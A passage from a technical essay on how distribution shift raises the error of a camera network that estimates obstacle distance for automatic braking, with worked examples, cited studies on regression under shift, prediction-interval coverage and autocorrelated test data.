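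The network's error has not risen in any kind of weather, so the entire 1.43 m increase comes from the change in the mix of weather.

This calculation needs a good estimate of the error in heavy rain, which is hard to get if heavy rain is rare in testing. A test set of 1,000 images would contain about ten taken in heavy rain. If their errors have a standard deviation of 4 m, the standard error of their average is 4/√10, or about 1.3 m. This adds 0.01 m of uncertainty to the test average but 0.4 m to the predicted average in use. Testing on more heavy-rain images would reduce this uncertainty, while adding more dry ones would hardly help.

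An engineer who does not know the error in each kind of weather can still put an upper limit on the average error in use. If P_use(x) is at most B times P_train(x) for every x, the average loss in use is at most B times the average loss before the shift. Heavy rain becomes 30 times as common here, so the average error in use is at most 30 × 0.11 m, or about 3.3 m. The true figure is less than half of that, because the limit covers the case where all the error before the shift came from heavy rain.

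A support gap removes this bound. If the training and test data contain no heavy rain, the ratio P_use(x) / P_train(x) is infinite for those images. The test average is then 0.06 m, and the average in use is 0.04 m plus 0.3 times an unmeasured error. An error of 5 m in heavy rain would again make the average 1.54 m, but 15 m would make it 4.54 m.

Chen and Xia obtain a different bound that survives a support gap. It requires a Lipschitz condition on the network, a limit L on how much its output can change for each unit of change in its input. For absolute error, their bound is

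error in use ≤ error before the shift + L · (input shift) + (concept shift)

The concept shift is their average over paired inputs, and the input shift is the average distance between the two inputs in a pair, plus a small term from the pairing method.

The resulting bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose every extra metre per second of speed adds 3 m to a car's stopping distance, and a component has learned this rule perfectly. All cars then start driving 2 m/s faster. L is 3 and the inputs have moved by 2 m/s, so the input term is 6 m. The paired stopping distances also differ by 6 m, so the concept term is 6 m too. The bound therefore allows an error of 12 m, although the true error is still zero. It is this loose because nothing in the training data guarantees that the component extrapolates correctly.

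The limit L is also hard to calculate for large networks. Chen and Xia suggest applying the bound to the features that such a network computes just before its last layer, which is simpler to analyse. In an object-recognition test using pictures of different styles, this version of the bound followed the trend of the true error but was looser.

### Target shift: old expectations about distance

A change in P(y) can add error in two ways. In one, as in the rain example, the network's average error rises because the distances at which it is less accurate become more common. Suppose the error is 0.15 m within the last 5 m of an approach and 0.05 m farther out. If a tenth of the images come from the last 5 m, the average error is 0.06 m. In a steady braking run, about 32% of the frames come from that range, which raises the average to about 0.08 m.

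The other way involves ambiguous images. When an image does not settle the distance, a well-trained network leans toward distances that were common in training. Suppose the image supplies a reading z, equal to the true distance plus Gaussian noise with variance N. The distances themselves have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance V. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

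estimate = (V · z + N · μ) / (V + N)

As the noise grows, the best estimate moves from the reading z toward the mean μ. If the mean distance changes by 15 m after deployment, the best estimate for the same image changes by 15 · N / (V + N) m, but the network still outputs the old estimate.

For clear images with a typical noise of 1 m (V = 100, N = 1), the old estimate differs from the best one by 0.15 m, and the root-mean-square error rises negligibly, from 1.00 m to 1.01 m. For blurred images (V = 100, N = 100), the difference is 7.5 m, and the root-mean-square error rises from 7.1 m to 10.3 m. Reporting the reading z alone would give an error of 10 m, so using what the network learned about typical distances now makes the estimate slightly worse.

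The direction of the error matters for safety because a car that overestimates distance brakes late. If traffic becomes 15 m closer on average, the network overestimates distances in blurred images by an average of 7.5 m. A change in how often familiar distances occur therefore poses little risk to a braking system when images are clear, but can be dangerous in spray or fog.

### Concept shift: a new meaning for the same image

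In a concept shift, the true output for a given image changes while the network's output stays the same, so the absolute error can rise by at most the size of the change. For example, if the control network switches to distances measured from the front bumper, every estimate becomes about 2 m too long. The average error then rises from 0.06 m to about 2 m, and a car that stops at an estimated distance of 2 m is already touching the obstacle.

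The size of this shift does not depend on how often any image occurs, because the error is the same for every image. Collecting more images with the old distances would not change its size.

### Label concept shift: the same distance in a different image

For a vehicle of a different size, the geometry of a simple pinhole camera gives the error. If a network relies on apparent width and has learned to expect a real width W₀, then for a vehicle of width W at distance d it will output

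estimate = d · W₀ / W

For the double-size vehicle, the error is half the true distance, or 20 m at 40 m. If such vehicles are spread evenly between 0 m and 50 m, the average error is 12.5 m. Images in which the vehicle looks near also become more common. If the network was equally accurate on all images before, this adds no error, and the whole increase comes from the changed relation between image and distance.

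When a vehicle is half the normal width, the estimated distance is twice the true distance, which delays braking. A simple controller might brake at 7 m/s² once the estimate falls to 30 m. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs about 29 m to stop, so it stops just short of a normal-width vehicle. With a half-width vehicle, the car starts braking at a true distance of 15 m and hits the vehicle at about 50 km/h.

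Absolute error assigns the same loss to a distance estimate that is 15 m too short and one that is 15 m too long, but the first makes the car brake early and the second may cause a crash. An engineer can choose a loss that penalises overestimates more heavily, and all the decompositions above still apply.

### The three simulated braking tests

The three tests that Cai and colleagues ran in 2021 offer a few observations to set beside these illustrations.

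The covariate shift test used 50 episodes with the rain setting drawn at random from 30 to 100, well above the training range. The paper plots the errors for one of these episodes and reports that the error can exceed 15 m. This is a peak, so it is not directly comparable with the average of 0.06 m in ordinary testing. Still, with a 15 m error, a car 20 m from an obstacle could receive an estimate of 35 m or 5 m.

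For target shift, Cai and colleagues explained in 2022 that they retrained the network without the images between 15 m and 45 m. In the plotted episode, the retrained network failed to estimate the distance accurately. The 2021 paper calls the errors large but gives no number.

For label concept shift, the 2021 paper reports collecting 100 episodes with the double-size vehicle, and the 2022 paper reports 50. The underestimates at the start of the plotted episode fit the pinhole calculation, in which the error is proportional to the distance and so largest at the start of an approach. Neither paper gives a figure to confirm that the estimates were half the true distance.

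The experiments were designed to test a detector, and the tables report alarm counts rather than error in metres. The experiments show that each condition can cause a serious failure, but they cannot establish which type of shift is worst, partly because the only error reported is a peak from a single rain episode.

A more basic problem is that nobody matched the shifts in magnitude. Doubling a vehicle's width is a drastic change, which causes an error of 20 m at 40 m under the pinhole calculation. A vehicle only 10% wider would cause an error of 3.6 m. A rain setting of 25 might also do much less harm than one of 100. Comparing one arbitrary amount of rain with one arbitrary change in vehicle size is therefore weak evidence about covariate shift and label concept shift in general. A fairer test would measure the error at many levels of each condition and weight the levels by how often the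 car will meet them.

The target-shift test also used a different network from the other two tests, and its errors depend on how that network fills in the support gap. If the network rounded every distance in the gap to the nearer edge, its average error there would be 7.5 m. If it interpolated smoothly, the error might be small. Neither result would show how much error an ordinary change in traffic adds. In 2021, Cai and colleagues only hypothesized that such a change may be critical for the braking system, and this test can't confirm or refute that.

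### Which type costs most in real data

The broadest evidence comes from tabular data rather than camera images. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets with naturally occurring shifts. They found that changes in P(y|x) were the most common, although machine-learning research has concentrated on changes in P(x). The conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, covered 169 pairs in which accuracy had fallen by more than 8 percentage points. A change in P(y|x) was the main cause of the drop in at least 80% of them.

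This result may not carry over to images. A table about people leaves out much that affects the outcome, as the census data without education did, and the missing variables can differ from place to place. An image usually contains most of what is needed to recognise the objects in it, and Wang and colleagues expect strong changes in P(y|x) to be rarer in vision. But estimating distance from a single image is more vulnerable to such changes than recognising a car, because the image may not show the vehicle's real size.

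Chen and Xia tested their bound on a regression task, using competition data to predict the temperature at which enzymes change state. The data had about 9,000 examples from 180 enzyme families. They trained a small network on 60 families and tested it on each of the other 120. The error followed the bound closely, and they concluded that a large change in the relation between features and temperature caused the failures.

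This conclusion warrants caution. Their measure of concept shift includes some of the effect of distance from the training data, as the example of the faster cars shows, and noise in the outputs can inflate it. They also chose the 60 training families because these had the smallest errors in a preliminary round of training, which may have left the more unusual families for testing. The result is still a useful warning that a regression component can fail because the same features go with different outputs than in training.

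*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports a classification experiment that suggests the opposite ranking. The experiment altered the training data and measured accuracy on an unchanged test set. Changing how often each class occurred, which the paper calls a "benign" shift, lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Adding noise to the inputs, which it calls "catastrophic", lowered accuracy by about 2 points at a noise level of 0.10 and caused severe, erratic failures at 0.15.

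The experiment does not fully support those labels. The largest change in class frequencies had a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, of about 0.29. With two classes, this corresponds to moving from an even split to about 86% and 14%. There is no common scale for comparing this change with a noise level of 0.15, so the comparison has the same flaw as one between rain and vehicle size. However, the small effect of class frequencies agrees with the Gaussian calculation, in which target shift is nearly harmless when the inputs are clear.

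The type of shift that adds the most error can depend on how engineers train the network. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky studied land-use classifiers trained on satellite images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. With ordinary training, most of the loss in accuracy came from changes in the distribution of the features the network computed. DANN, a method that trains a network to compute features that look alike in both periods, reduced that part of the loss. But the relation between features and land use then changed more, and accuracy on the newer images was no better.

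Real shifts also tend to combine several types. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes such joint shifts as "more common than not in healthcare". Singh and colleagues studied two applied cases, hospital readmission and health insurance. In both, they found subgroups harmed by changed inputs and subgroups harmed by a changed relation between inputs and outputs.

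None of these studies measured the error of a camera that estimates distance, so they do not show which type would add the most error in the braking system. The answer also depends on where the car drives. With the illustrative errors above, heavy rain in 1% of cases adds about 0.05 m to the average error, and double-size vehicles in 2% of cases add 0.25 m. In a region where heavy rain occurs in 30% of cases, it adds about 1.5 m, six times as much as the large vehicles.

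## Why a numerical output is more exposed than a class label

Heavy rain and oversized vehicles would cause errors in a classifier too. To separate the effect of the numerical output from the difficulty of the task, this section compares the braking system's perception network with a hypothetical classifier that sorts the same images into ten 5 m distance bands, from 0–5 m to 45–50 m. The two differ in how large their losses can become, how they react to small changes inside the network, what they output for unfamiliar images, and whether their output includes a confidence score.

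### A loss with no upper limit

Suppose a shift causes a 15 m error on 1% of images and leaves predictions for the rest almost perfect. Cai and colleagues saw errors of about this size in heavy rain. The regression network's mean squared error rises by 0.01 × 15² = 2.25 m². If the same shift puts all those images in the wrong band, the classifier's error rate rises by only 0.01.

If a loss always lies between 0 and M, a shift of any type that moves a share δ of the probability in P(x, y) from some cases to others can raise the average loss by at most M · δ. For the 0-or-1 loss used with class labels, M is 1, so the average can rise by at most δ. Absolute and squared error have no upper bound, so even a tiny share of bad cases can raise the average by any amount.

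Engineers can limit the error by clipping every estimate to the training range of 0 m to 50 m. If the true value is also in that range, the error cannot exceed 50 m. A shift in 1% of cases could then add at most 0.5 m to the mean absolute error and 25 m² to the mean squared error. Clipping is easy to implement, but an error well below 50 m can still cause a stop outside the 2 m window.

The contrast between 2.25 and 0.01 also comes partly from the units. The same 15 m errors add 0.15 m to the mean absolute error. If the developers count an estimate as a failure whenever it is more than 1 m off, the failure rate rises by 0.01, as it does for the classifier. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, which also has no upper limit. Both kinds of component can therefore have a bounded or an unbounded loss, depending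 on which loss the developers choose.

A bounded loss does not limit the harm either. If an obstacle is 9 m away, a classifier that puts it in the 10–15 m band and one that puts it in the 45–50 m band both incur a loss of 1, although only the second error is likely to cause a crash. Squared error would at least be larger for a numerical estimate in the second band.

The numerical output creates one exposure that the choice of loss cannot remove. The regression network can output any number, so the control network can receive combinations of distance and speed that never arose in its training. The band classifier can pass only ten different values to the control network, and engineers can test the car's response to each of them at many speeds.

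### No margin to absorb small changes

The last layer of a network takes as input a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the image. In a regression network with features z, the output is w · z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. A classifier has separate weights wₖ and bias bₖ for each class k. It computes a score wₖ · z + bₖ for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

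Suppose there are no bias terms and a change in the camera multiplies every feature by 1.1. A distance estimate of 40 m then becomes 44 m. The same change multiplies the classifier's ten scores by 1.1, so the band with the highest score stays the same.

Bias terms reduce this difference between regression and classification. If the regressor's bias b is 25 m, only the other 15 m of the 40 m estimate grows, and the estimate becomes 41.5 m. In the classifier, the features grow while the bias terms stay fixed, so the top class can change if two scores were close.

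More generally, any change δ in the features changes the regression output by w · δ, which is zero only if δ is perpendicular to w. The classifier keeps its label until another score overtakes the leading one. The leading score's margin over the others protects the label from small shifts, but a shift that exceeds the margin changes the label all at once. For example, an image taken at 19.9 m can land in the next band after a change that would move the regression output by a few centimetres.

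A controller can often tolerate a moderate numerical error, especially if it keeps adjusting. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its distance estimates are all 10% too long. If it brakes at a fixed 7 m/s² once the estimate falls to 30 m, it starts braking at a true distance of 27.3 m and hits the obstacle at about 15 km/h. If it instead adjusts its braking to stop at an estimated 2 m, it needs about 7.9 m/s² and stops at a true distance of 1.8 m, well inside the window of 1 m to 3 m. The second controller succeeds because a proportional error shrinks as the car gets closer. A constant error of 2 m would not shrink, and small errors in continuous actions can compound in other closed loops.

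Domain adaptation adjusts a network trained in one setting for use in another, usually with few or no true outputs from the new one. Many methods, such as DANN, make the features look alike in both settings. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Subspace Distance for Domain Adaptation Regression*, found that this changes the scale of the features and makes regression networks harder to adapt. They concluded that regression, unlike classification, is not robust to feature scaling. Their method, RSD, aligns the directions in which the features vary without changing the features' scale.

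Nejjar, Wang and Fink (2023), in *DARE-GRAM*, looked at the last layer itself. If Z holds the features of each example in a row and Y lists the true outputs, the weights with the smallest squared error are

w = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ ZᵀY

The inverse can turn a small difference in features into a large one. If a feature's variance is 0.01 in training and 0.0025 in use, they differ by less than 0.01, but their inverses are 100 and 400. Nejjar and colleagues argue that two settings with closely aligned features may therefore still need different last layers. But if one linear rule fits both settings exactly, ZᵀY changes to match and the weights are the same. The weights can differ when the rule fits only approximately or the examples are few and noisy. Nejjar and colleagues' method keeps only the directions in which the features vary most and aligns both the angles and the scale.

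Sim and Kim (2026), in *WhiteCon*, cast doubt on the claim that adaptation works best when it keeps features near their original scale. They adapted networks that estimate the angle of a person's head from images of women to images of men. Without adaptation, the overall size of the features was 19.76. RSD stayed closest to this, at 20.91, while MMD, an older method, raised it to 26.42. Yet MMD performed slightly better, with an R² (the share of the variation in the true outputs that the model explains) of 0.80 against 0.79 for RSD. Sim and Kim found no consistent relation between scale and performance.

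A difference of 0.01 in one comparison is weak evidence against the earlier finding. The networks also trained on 50 labelled images of men, so their last layers could adjust to a new scale. A deployed braking network has a fixed last layer, so the arithmetic of the 40 m estimate still holds for it. Sim and Kim's result is a reason not to judge how well an adapted network will perform by feature scale alone.

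Regression networks also seem to use very few of the directions available to their features. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) examined networks with 2,048 features each. In a network that read digits from photographs of house numbers and output them as quantities, the features varied in only 14 independent directions. They varied in 76 in a network that estimated age from faces, and in about 35 in networks that estimated head angles.

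This matters for adaptation because the standard approach matches the mean and variance of each feature separately, using a formula that divides by the variance. Unused features have zero variance, so the calculation diverged on two of the four datasets. Adachi and colleagues aligned only the directions in use and gave more weight to those with a larger effect on the output. After severe image corruption such as noise and blur, the age network's R² was 0.02. Standard alignment raised it to 0.71, and their method raised it to 0.73. When they applied the house-number network to handwritten digits, their method raised R² only from 0.41 to 0.51.

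The unused directions may be a weak point under shift. If the features never vary in a direction during training, the training data provide no evidence about the correct weight for that direction. An unfamiliar image that moves the features that way could therefore change the output by an arbitrary amount, although experiments on unfamiliar images suggest that the change is often more orderly.

### An ordinary-looking number for a strange image

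*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2023) reports that a network's outputs often drift toward a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the network's best guess without seeing the input, which is the single output with the smallest average loss on the training data. For squared error this is the mean of the true outputs in training, and for absolute error it is the median. Both are about 25 m for the braking network.

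Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how features pass through the network's layers. Training tunes each layer's weights to the few directions in which the features of training images vary. The features of an unfamiliar image lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of them, until the bias terms dominate the output. Since the bias terms are the same for every image, the output is nearly constant, and in trained networks this constant was close to the best guess.

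A small model, trained to distinguish a set of inputs from the training data, measured how unfamiliar the set was. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant guess. This pattern appeared in eight datasets, with three loss functions and with both image and text networks. One exception was adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. Only two of the datasets had continuous true outputs, and the networks trained on them predicted a mean and a standard deviation, so the evidence for a network that outputs a single distance is indirect.

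If heavy rain reduced the braking network to its constant guess, the network would output 25 m wherever the obstacle was. With obstacles spread evenly between 0 m and 50 m, the average absolute error would be 12.5 m, the same as for the double-size vehicle in the pinhole calculation. The double-size vehicle always looks too close, but the constant guess would make every obstacle nearer than 25 m look too far away. This overestimate would grow as the car approached, reaching 20 m when the obstacle was 5 m away.

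A partial drift is harder to notice. If the output is halfway between the true distance and 25 m, an obstacle at 40 m appears to be at 32.5 m, and one at 10 m appears to be at 17.5 m. The estimate therefore falls by only 15 m while the car covers 30 m, so the car seems to be approaching at half its real speed.

The band classifier's probabilities would drift as well, but toward each band's frequency in training, about 10% for each of the ten. Engineers can easily set an alarm for such an even spread. An estimate of 25 m is a normal output, so a check for impossible distances would not catch it.

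The fallback value depends on the training set and the loss. When Cai and colleagues removed all images with distances between 15 m and 45 m, the mean of the remaining distances fell to about 17.5 m. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a loss whose best constant guess is a cautious action, and tested this on classifiers that could abstain. In the braking system, a loss that penalises each metre of overestimate nine times as heavily as a metre of underestimate would make 5 m the best constant guess, so the car would brake hard when it could not interpret the image.

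Other components extrapolate differently. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, so its output eventually follows a straight line if an input keeps moving in one direction. Decision-tree methods keep outputting the value they learned at the edge of the training data.

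Two cases show how much this matters. In the first, a component has learned to infer distance from apparent width for obstacles up to 50 m away, and the next obstacle is 80 m away. In the second, a component has learned stopping distances under braking at 7 m/s² from training speeds spread evenly up to 20 m/s, and the car is now travelling at 30 m/s.

| | Distance to obstacle | Stopping distance |
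|---|---|---|
| True value | 80 m | 64 m |
| Straight-line continuation | 69 m | 57 m |
| Value at the edge of the training data | 50 m | 29 m |
| Best constant guess (squared error) | 25 m | 10 m |

The same tendency to underestimate when extrapolating can be safe in one component and dangerous in another. A car brakes early if it underestimates the distance to an obstacle, but late if it underestimates its own stopping distance.

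Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, give a real example of these differences. They trained models to predict the heating load of buildings with glazing ratios of at most 25%, then tested them on buildings with a ratio of 40%, where the observed average load was 25.4 kWh/m². A group of ReLU networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. Two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns to its prior average away from the training data, predicted 21.9.

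Extrapolating along a straight line can give a larger error than predicting a constant, because the trend may continue in the wrong direction. Averaged over the seven datasets in the benchmark, the same kind of network ensemble had about twice the error of the best tree-based methods after a severe shift.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Kang and colleagues studied images and text, which can differ from the training data in thousands of directions that the network never learned to use. The engineering models had between 4 and 15 inputs, and the shifts often moved the data further along a variable the model already relied on. In the braking system, the perception network's output is therefore more likely to drift toward 25 m, while the control network, which receives only a distance and a speed, is more likely to continue a trend. The braking experiments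 do not directly support either prediction, because they report an error of more than 15 m in heavy rain but not whether the distance was overestimated or underestimated.

### No confidence score

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, while a plain regression network outputs one number, such as a distance. Adachi and colleagues point out that regression networks therefore can't use a popular method of adapting to new conditions, which adjusts the network until its class probabilities are more decisive. Monitors for regression networks also lack the information that these probabilities provide.

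However, class probabilities are far from reliable as a warning. Kang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers made confident errors on unfamiliar inputs, but also one in which classifiers were less confident on such inputs than on familiar ones. If apparent size were the only cue, the band classifier would place the double-size vehicle in the band for half its true distance, with its usual confidence.

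Engineers can also add a measure of uncertainty to a regression network. A common one is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Split conformal prediction constructs such intervals for any trained network:

1. Set aside a calibration set of n examples that the network did not train on.
2. Calculate the absolute error on each of them and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
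3. For 90% intervals, take the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and call it q.
4. For each new image, output the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With the braking system's 3,980 calibration images, q is the 3,583rd smallest error. If a new image is exchangeable with them, its error is equally likely to take any of the 3,981 ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than q is at least 3,583/3,981, or just over 90%. This holds for any network, regardless of its accuracy.

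The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all images. If 1% of the calibration images show heavy rain and the intervals miss in all of them, overall coverage can still be 90% if coverage in other weather is 90.9%. The interval also has the same width for every image. Suppose q is 0.13 m and a cloudburst pushes the estimate to 25 m when the obstacle is at 10 m. The output is then "24.87 m to 25.13 m", which is as narrow as the interval around an accurate estimate. The cloudburst has broken exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer applies.

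Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, measured how badly prediction intervals fail under distribution shift. They assembled eight image datasets, two synthetic and six real, and made two variants of each synthetic one. They tested ten methods with a target of 90% coverage, after adjusting each method's intervals to cover exactly 90% of a validation set from the training distribution.

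In the first synthetic task, a network counts the cells in a microscope image, and in the second, it estimates the angle of a chair. The "tails" variants leave both ends of the range out of the training data. Cell counts run from 50 to 150 in training and from 1 to 200 in testing, and chair angles run from 15° to 75° in training and from 0° to 90° in testing. The "gap" variants leave out the middle of the range, which is 50 to 150 cells or 30° to 60°. Both variants are target shifts with a support gap, like Cai and colleagues' test with the missing distances.

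Five of the methods always give an interval: conformal prediction, an ensemble of five networks whose disagreement sets the width, a "Gaussian" network that outputs a mean and a variance, an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, and quantile regression, which outputs the two ends of the interval. The table gives the percentage of test images whose interval contained the true value.

| Method | Cells | Cells, tails | Cells, gap | Chairs | Chairs, tails | Chairs, gap |
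|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 91.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 90.5 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Ensemble | 89.9 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian | 90.3 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 90.2 | 62.3 | 69.4 |
| Gaussian ensemble | 90.1 | 58.7 | 70.7 | 91.0 | 61.7 | 73.1 |
| Quantile regression | 90.5 | 52.2 | 64.5 | 90.6 | 66.1 | 69.6 |

The averages overstate how well the methods handle unfamiliar images, because many of the test images are still familiar. In the chair tails test, the training range covers two thirds of the full range of angles. If test angles are evenly spread and coverage stays at 90% for the familiar ones, those contribute 60 percentage points. Conformal prediction's total coverage was 61.6%, so its intervals would have contained the true angle in only about 5% of the unfamiliar cases. The same calculation gives about 20% for the cell tails, 18% for the chair gap and 37%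 for the cell gap. By these estimates, conformal prediction did better across a gap than beyond the ends of the range, perhaps because the network could interpolate between familiar examples on either side.

Coverage was also below 90% for all five methods on all six real datasets. It was 82% to 89% on the two mildest shifts, one of which was from satellite images of some African countries to images of others. It was 60% to 80% for heart volumes, where the training images showed the heart after contraction and the test images showed it before. Most methods reached only 55% to 70% on tissue images from a different hospital.

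The other five methods could withhold a prediction. The best of the three based on a single Gaussian network did so when an image's features were unlike those in training. On the four shifted synthetic datasets, it made predictions for about half to two thirds of the images, and coverage on those images stayed between 89% and 91%. On the heart images, it rejected 29% of cases, but coverage rose only from about 73% to 75%. Gustafsson and colleagues could not fully explain why a method that worked well on synthetic images failed on real ones. They warn that a theoretical coverage guarantee can create a false sense of security if nobody checks its assumptions.

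The benchmark includes no classifiers, so it cannot show that regression is more vulnerable than classification. Conformal prediction can also produce sets of class labels with a coverage guarantee, and that guarantee depends on exchangeability too. The results do show that, when conditions change, adding an interval to a distance estimate does not make up for the missing confidence score.

More recent work has not solved the problem. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95%. Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. After a severe shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval covered between 40% and 75% on average. Average coverage was 46% on the five datasets with values beyond the training range, such as ship speeds higher than any in the training data. Coverage fell furthest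 where the error of the underlying predictions had grown most.

The methods failed in different ways. Conformal prediction around a tree-based model kept its intervals narrow while the errors grew. The ensemble of networks tended to give wider intervals where errors were larger, but the intervals were still too narrow, and average coverage was 60%. Gaussian processes had higher coverage because their intervals grew wider farther from the data. On one dataset, with the default settings, they covered every test point, but their intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of true values, which would be 100 m for the braking system.

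The twelfth method reweights the calibration examples to resemble the new inputs and gives no answer when too few of those examples are relevant. After a severe shift, it gave no answer in 85% of cases on average. When it answered, its coverage was usually close to the target, but on a dataset of concrete strength it answered in 3% of cases and covered only 67% of those.

*SteelAgent*, a November 2026 paper on predicting the properties of steel, reports a similar drop. On a data source left out of training, its 90% intervals for tensile strength had coverage of about 38%, which is 52.4 percentage points below the target.

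Some shifts are hard to see in the inputs. Lawal and colleagues trained models to convert the readings of a cheap air-quality sensor into carbon monoxide levels, using data from before December 2004, and tested them on the following winter. For any single input, at most 1.6% of the new values lay outside the training range. The main change was in how the readings related to gas levels, because of the cold and the ageing of the sensor. A Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained the true level in only 69% to 74% of cases in each month from December to March. The same change would have affected a classifier that sorted the readings into "safe" and "unsafe" air, with little unusual in its inputs to lower its confidence.

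## Sampling and splitting data from a system that changes over time

The air-quality models lost accuracy even though their outputs had no effect on the air. A braking system's data can also violate the i.i.d. assumption without such feedback. If a human drives while the perception network only logs its distance estimates, the network's errors cannot change the images it receives next. Successive frames still resemble one another, and their distribution still changes, both within one approach and over months.

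### How many independent frames a recording is worth

If the network's error is unusually large on one frame, it is probably large on the next frame too, 50 milliseconds later. A first-order autoregressive signal is the simplest model of this:

eₜ = ρ · eₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here eₜ is the deviation of frame t's error from the long-run average, uₜ is fresh noise, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of neighbouring frames. Errors k frames apart have correlation ρᵏ.

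If each of n values has variance σ², the variance of their mean is the sum of all their covariances divided by n²:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n²) · [n + 2 Σ (n − k) ρᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

For independent values this is σ²/n. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, therefore defines the effective number n_eff as the value that makes the variance equal to σ²/n_eff. If the recording is much longer than the correlation lasts, n − k is close to n wherever ρᵏ matters, and ρ + ρ² + … adds up to ρ/(1 − ρ). This gives

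n_eff ≈ n / [1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ)] = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

With a correlation of 0.95, 10,000 frames are equivalent to 10,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 256, independent ones, so the standard error of their mean is about six times σ/√n. In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, the same correlation would raise the standard error from 0.002 m to 0.012 m.

A faster camera doesn't help because, as Zięba shows, n_eff cannot exceed T/(2T₀), where T is the length of the recording and T₀ is the time the correlation takes to fall to about 37%. Here T is 500 seconds and T₀ is just under one second, so the limit is also about 256. If an engineer keeps only every twentieth frame, the remaining 500 frames carry about as much information as 236 independent ones, and there are far fewer true distances to measure.

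The relevant correlation is between the frames' errors, because the error is what is being averaged. Two frames can look almost identical and still have unrelated errors. The formula also assumes that the correlation fades as frames get further apart, but a dirty lens or an unusually large vehicle can affect a whole run. Suppose the errors of any two frames in the same run have a correlation of 0.2, however far apart the frames are. Then 100 runs of 100 frames give as much information about the average error as 10,000/(1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 481, independent frames. Making the runs longer could never raise this number above 500, but adding more runs could.

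Weather persists even longer. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates effective sample sizes from the probabilities of switching between regimes. Suppose that each hour, dry weather has a 1% chance of turning wet and wet weather has a 4% chance of turning dry. The correlation between one hour and the next is then 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95, so a log of 10,000 hours, about 14 months, is again equivalent to only 256 independent hours. In the long run, 20% of hours are wet. An engineer who estimated that share from the log would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the hours were independent.

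The outcome of a safety test can depend on whether the tester counts frames or runs as trials. A tester who sees no failures needs 299 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The braking system's camera records 299 frames in 15 seconds, but collecting 299 separate runs takes much longer.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, compared counting frames with counting whole recordings on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Their system detects cars with a laser scanner and rejects detections that are too uncertain. They tested whether a rejection threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, would keep the share of wrong detections below a set limit in another, such as rain. When they counted frames, they found violations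 of the limit after applying the threshold to rain, to far distances or to a different detector. When they counted whole recordings, the violations were no longer statistically established, but neither dataset was large enough to show that the system met any target limit. The thresholds may still fail in rain, but there are too few recordings to tell.

### Drift within a run and over months

An autoregressive signal with a constant ρ below 1 settles into a stationary state, in which every value has the same distribution. A long enough recording then covers the whole distribution. A braking run is not stationary, because it starts with a distant vehicle and ends with a close one. In 2021, Cai and colleagues saw an effect of this change in a run without dataset shift. As the vehicle ahead filled more of the image, one version of their detector scored the frames as more unusual, though not enough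 to raise an alarm.

Keeping fewer frames from each run does not remove this drift. However, if the runs are independent draws from one population of approaches, an engineer can treat each run as a single example and average the error over runs. This works no matter how the frames within a run drift or depend on one another.

The population of runs also changes over months. Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales for a robot: a single decision, an episode such as one delivery, and the longer cycle of deployment and retraining. Averaging over runs accounts for changes on the episode timescale, but not for wear and seasons, which act on the longest timescale.

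Suppose a component predicts a car's stopping distance, which is 29 m at 20 m/s when the brakes are new. Wear adds 1% of this distance each month, and the component does not receive the date. If engineers train it on a random sample of one year's stops and test it on the rest, it learns the mid-year value and is wrong by 3%, or 0.9 m, on average. If they train it on the first nine months and test it on the last three, the average error is 6%, or 1.7 m. A component trained on the whole first year would be wrong by an average of 12%, or 3.5 m, in the following year. The split by date predicts this later error better than the random split does, but still underestimates it because the test period comes too soon after training. The gap between training and testing should match the time the component will be in service without an update.

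A year of data contains only one winter, so even a million winter frames cannot show how much winters differ from year to year.

### Splitting by run, site or date

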